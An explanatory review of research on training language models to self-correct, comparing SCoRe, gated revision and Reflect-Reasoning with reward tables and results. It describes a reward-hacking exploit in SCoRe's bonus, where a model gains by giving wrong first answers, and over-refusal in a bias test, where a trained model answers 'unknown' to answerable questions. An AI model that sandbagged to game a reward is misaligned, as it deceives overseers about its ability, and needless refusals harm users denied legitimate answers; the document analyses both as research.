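The obvious approach is to collect successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this before building their own method, SCoRe, as described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, and tested it on 500 competition mathematics problems. After each answer, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution.

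| Training | First answers right | Right after revision | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
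| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all 500 problems. Training on successful corrections alone made the model change even more right answers to wrong ones than before, while pairing wrong answers with right ones reduced such changes. In both cases, adding examples in which a right answer stayed right made these changes less common, but it also made the model less likely to change wrong answers, and in one version the model stopped correcting anything.

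Kumar and colleagues give two explanations for why a model trained on example corrections doesn't learn to correct its own answers well. The first is that the examples contain the old model's mistakes, while the trained model makes different ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own. The second is that the model can do well on the training problems by writing the best first answer it can and repeating it. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for the second answer improved both answers, but the second was still hardly better than the first.

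### A bonus for improvement

SCoRe trains the model in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the untrained model would have written. The model therefore still has mistakes to correct and can't succeed just by improving its first answer. (*PAG* (2025), a later method that trains answering and self-checking together, does without this warm-up.) In the second stage, each right answer earns a point, and the second answer also earns a bonus:

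bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

The multiplier α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Changing a wrong answer to a right one earns a bonus of α points, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses α points. The bonus is zero if both answers are right or both are wrong.

After this training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas it had lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 11.2 points. Kumar and colleagues report the difference, 15.6 points, as the improvement in self-correction. Of that, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of all problems where revision corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, although the trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct.

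The 15.6 points also depend on a review message that worked unusually badly for the untrained model, which lost only one point with Self-Refine's prompts. A more useful comparison is with a model that Kumar and colleagues trained to answer once. That model got 61.8% of problems right on its first attempt, while SCoRe got 64.4% right after two, a difference of 13 problems. Revision helped more in programming, where it added 3.0 points before training and 12.2 after.

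SCoRe's results carried over only partly to newer models. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) rebuilt the method for two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, and first answers improved on both. They then gave each model a right answer and another model's mistaken argument against it. Kumar and colleagues had not trained SCoRe to resist arguments, so this tested whether the skill transfers, and it mostly didn't. The SCoRe version of Qwen kept the right answer 49.6% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the untrained version. For Gemma, the figures were 31.9% and 24.8%.

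### Making a needless revision cost something

In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) train a model to do gated revision in a single pass, writing a critique before each verdict. The first stage of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and correct verdicts. The second stage rewards a correct final answer and subtracts points for revising.

The table shows the total points for each outcome, excluding points for format. The SCoRe column uses a multiplier of 10, as Abbasloo and Cheng did. The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

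| First answer | Final answer | SCoRe | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Left alone | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Rewritten, still right | 2 | 0.5 |
| Right | Rewritten, now wrong | −9 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Rewritten, now right | 11 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Left alone | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rewritten, still wrong | 0 | −0.3 |

SCoRe's reward is far higher for making a mistake and fixing it than for being right from the start, so a model could raise its score by getting its first answers wrong. Kumar and colleagues' model evidently didn't learn to do this, since its first answers improved, but Abbasloo and Cheng report that the exploit appeared in their own code. Han and colleagues' reward removes the incentive by subtracting a tenth of a point even when the repair succeeds.

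As a side effect of the penalty for failed repairs, a model can score better by approving an answer it has identified as wrong than by trying to fix it. Revising improves its expected score only if the chance of fixing the answer, r, is above 0.25, because 0.9r − 0.3(1 − r) is positive only then.

The trained models averaged between 34.3% and 48.0% across eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, while the same models prompted with Self-Refine averaged between 8.6% and 38.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems produced most of this gain. The full method scored 0.7 to 2.6 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning, and its outputs were shorter, by nearly half on one mathematics test.

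Training made the judge stricter. Among the answers that Qwen2.5-7B passed, the share that were right rose from 41% to 75%. But its false-alarm rate, the share of right answers it flagged, also rose, from 7% to 24%. The penalty for needless revision therefore matters more after training.

### Learning to apply principles the model hasn't seen

Training a model to follow a principle such as "be friendly" has to rely on a judge, because there is no answer key for a program to check against, as there is in mathematics. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a method in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*. It builds on Reflect, the prompted form of gated revision that Bell and colleagues published earlier. They wanted a model that could apply whatever constitution a developer puts in its prompt.

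The training starts with imitation:

1. The model drafts a reply to a prompt while following 8 to 15 principles, which the software draws at random from a pool of 125.
2. GPT-4.1, a larger model, briefly assesses the draft against the principles and ends with one word, KEEP or REVISE.
3. If the word is REVISE, GPT-4.1 also writes a critique and a new reply.
4. The researchers discard some of the KEEP examples, so that two-thirds of those left contain a revision. The model then learns to write the whole sequence itself, from draft to final reply, in a single pass.

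The model then goes through reinforcement learning, writing four of these sequences for each prompt. A GPT model makes the comparisons used in the score. The points below are the published weights multiplied by the published scores.

| Part of the score | Best case | Worst case | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | +0.2 | 0 | Sequences with missing or inconsistent parts |
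| Draft against the untrained model's reply | +0.2 | −0.2 | Weak drafts that make any revision look good |
| Revision against the model's own draft | +0.2 | −0.06 | Rewrites that make the reply worse |
| Bonus for winning both comparisons | +0.4 | 0 | Better revisions at the expense of drafts, or the reverse |
| Final reply's rank among the four | +0.2 | −0.2 | Too little difference between scores to learn from |
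| Length | 0 | −0.1 | Padding |

The length penalty starts at 512 tokens and grows steadily up to the maximum length. It is based on the length of the whole sequence, including the draft and the critique, so it penalizes a long but useful critique as much as a padded reply.

The penalty for a losing revision is very small. A model that keeps its draft gets no points from the revision comparison. If it revises and wins, it gets 0.2 points, or 0.6 if its draft also beat the untrained model's reply. If it revises and loses, it loses 0.06 points. When the draft beat the untrained model's reply, revising therefore raises the average reward as long as the model wins more than once for every ten losses, ignoring rank and length. A bad revision can also lose points through the ranking, but the reward still strongly favors revising. For Mistral-7B, the researchers set the penalty for losing to zero.

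### Results on unseen principles

Bell and colleagues trained five models and tested them on 16 principles held out of training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which reply in each pair followed the principles better, and a tie counted as half a win. The trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with untrained models that had the principles in their prompt, and 66.8% to 86.9% with untrained models prompted to critique and revise.

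The table shows the comparison with prompted revision. "Both revised" includes only those prompts in the unseen-principles test for which both methods rewrote the draft. The last two columns are averages over several test sets.

| Model | Unseen principles | Finance | Medicine | Both revised | Drafts revised, prompted and trained | Extra length of final reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9% | 80.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% | 63%, 91% | 64% |
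| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5% | 71.8% | 86.3% | 58.6% | not given | 134% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2% | 57.2% | 79.8% | 64.6% | 21%, 100% | 163% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0% | 58.5% | 59.9% | 76.9% | 99%, 99% | 41% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8% | 68.1% | 76.4% | 55.0% | 47%, 97% | 63% |

The finance and medical tests use professional codes of conduct, which differ considerably from the general values in the training pool. All five models did worse on the finance test than on the medical one. On finance, Mistral won only 51.5% of comparisons against a plain prompt containing the principles.

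Bell and colleagues put a third field, law, in an appendix because they didn't trust the judge there. With 12 legal principles, the trained Qwen model won 12.0% of comparisons against prompted revision, and with all 53 it won 47.3%. Their distrust is reasonable, because the judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 59% of legal comparisons against plain prompting, and on 90% or more in the other fields. The human raters preferred the trained model in law, but they saw only about 30 legal comparisons, so its performance in that field is unknown.

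Compared with prompted revision, training also lowered the rate at which four of the models violated unseen principles, by 2.7 to 5.4 percentage points. Qwen's rate didn't change significantly.

### Better revisions or more of them

Bell and colleagues argue that the trained models not only revise more often but also reason better about principles. The four trained models with published rates revised at least 91% of their drafts, while the prompted version of Qwen revised only 21%. Many of the comparisons are therefore between a revised reply and an unrevised first draft.

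When both methods revised, the advantage shrank for both Olmo models and for Qwen. Olmo-3-7B's 55.0% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, as is the larger Olmo model's 58.6%, which is based on only 70 prompts. Tulu kept most of its lead. Mistral is the clearest test because it revised nearly every draft with or without training, and the trained version still won 77% of comparisons. Training therefore improved the revisions of some models, but most of Olmo-3-7B's gain seems to come from revising more often.

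Longer replies may explain part of the trained models' lead. Their final replies averaged 568 tokens, compared with 284 for prompted revision, and judges often favour longer answers, though this one was instructed not to. Bell and colleagues separately analysed cases where both methods revised and the trained model's reply was no longer than its rival's. Tulu won 75.8% of these and Mistral 73.1%, so length doesn't explain their lead. Olmo-3-7B won 45.2%, on 62 prompts. The two larger models had so few such cases (9 and 11) that the researchers left them out, so it is unknown how much of their lead is due to length.

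Training reduces total tokens by 38%, from 3,487 to 2,148 per prompt, because the model no longer needs instructions for each step. But the trained model writes 1,424 tokens, compared with 805 for prompted revision, and developers usually pay more for each token a model writes than for each one it reads. At these averages, the trained model costs more when the price of a written token is above about 3.2 times that of a read token.

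Some of the improvement could also come from GPT-4.1, which wrote the training examples. Bell and colleagues checked this with Tulu. After only imitating those examples, Tulu beat prompted revision 64.4% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning raised that to 79.7% with the untrained Tulu model as judge and to 86.9% with the GPT judge. A model can therefore learn a good deal from its own judgments, at least once it has learned the procedure from a stronger model's examples.

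### What people thought of the replies

Bell and colleagues recruited 162 people to compare replies under the same principles. On the unseen principles, the majority preferred the trained model in all 29 comparisons with plain prompting, and the trained model won 76.8% of 28 comparisons with prompted revision. The paper names Olmo-3-7B as the source of the replies in one place and Tulu in another.

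The people and the judge favoured the same method but often disagreed about individual replies. When the trained model was compared with prompted revision, the judge matched the people's majority view 61% of the time on the unseen principles and 47% of the time in finance. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others only 66% and 43% of the time, so the task was hard for everyone. On the unseen principles, the trained model won 69.9% of these comparisons when each person's vote was counted separately, and 83.7% when the judge decided. Its advantage over prompted revision is probably real but smaller than the main results suggest.

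The researchers also trained Olmo-3-7B with a version of Constitutional AI. With the test principles in both models' prompts, the Reflect-Reasoning model beat the resulting model in 77.1% of comparisons on general principles, 72.4% in medicine and 59.0% in finance. This result is useful to a developer who expects to change the constitution after training. It is weaker evidence about Constitutional AI as originally used, because the replica had one round of critique and revision instead of four, and used direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. Constitutional AI is also meant to teach a fixed set of principles, and the test used new ones.

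### Refusals after training

Across all five models and the three main test sets, the trained models refused 3,179 times. The untrained models refused about as often, 3,224 times with the principles in their prompt (plain prompting) and 3,175 times with prompted revision. But the trained models gave fewer blunt refusals, meaning ones with neither a reason nor an alternative based on the principles. Blunt refusals made up 7.5% of the trained models' refusals, compared with 18.1% for plain prompting and 14.3% for prompted revision. The trained models offered an alternative based on the principles in 91% of refusals, compared with 66% for plain prompting.

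These totals don't measure over-refusal. Many of the prompts came from red-team collections, so a large share of the refusals may have been right, and a model could become more or less likely to answer questions like the shopkeeper's without changing the total. Tulu's results on the unseen-principles test are mildly encouraging. It refused 34.8% of prompts before training and 28.8% after, and it substantially helped with a harmful request only once before and once after. Some of the refusals that disappeared were therefore probably unnecessary.

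Other researchers have tested their models directly on harmless prompts, as Cao and colleagues did for Answer-Then-Check. *QA-LIGN* (2025), which trains a model against a fixed constitution, reports false refusals in 0.67% of its trials with 200 harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for a version trained by direct preference optimisation. Bell and colleagues could have run a similar test on their models.

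Their bias test suggests why it would matter. It uses questions about people from different social groups, like the earlier one about Mark and Margaret. The text gives the answer to half of the questions, and the right reply to the rest is "unknown". With a constitution against stereotyping in the prompt, training reduced accuracy on the answerable questions from 48.8% to 5.4%, because the model kept replying "unknown" to harmless questions it should have answered. The constitution included instructions to reply "unknown" when the text left the answer open, but also to base answers on the text. Without a constitution, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 80.0%. Bell and colleagues focus on the reduction in bias in their main discussion and report the loss of accuracy in an appendix.

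### Whether the penalties make the difference

Bell and colleagues didn't remove the penalties one at a time, so we can't tell from their results which ones matter. Mistral's training had no penalty for a losing revision, but Mistral revised almost everything before training too, and it differs from the other models in too many ways for a fair comparison. Han and colleagues found that their two-stage rewards worked better than a reward for the final answer alone, but they changed the stages and the penalties together.

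Kumar and colleagues tested SCoRe without its bonus, which includes the heavy penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Accuracy after revision was 62.6% instead of 64.4%, a difference of nine problems. Omitting the first stage had a larger effect, with 15 fewer problems solved. Both effects are modest on a test of this size.

Abbasloo and Cheng changed the size of a single penalty. In their method, Self-Disagreement, a model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges that argument and then gives a final answer. It loses half a point for abandoning a right answer, and half a point for keeping a wrong one despite a correct argument against it. They included the second penalty because without it the model could learn never to change its answer.

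| Qwen3-8B | Kept right answers against wrong arguments | Accepted right arguments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| Both penalties at 0.5 | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |
| Penalty for clinging raised to 2 | 84.1% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training made the model much less likely to change its answers, and only some of that was an improvement in judgment. In this experiment, quadrupling the penalty for keeping a wrong answer made the model change its answers more often in response to both right and wrong arguments. The average hardly moved, and the larger penalty did little to improve the model's judgment of when to change an answer.
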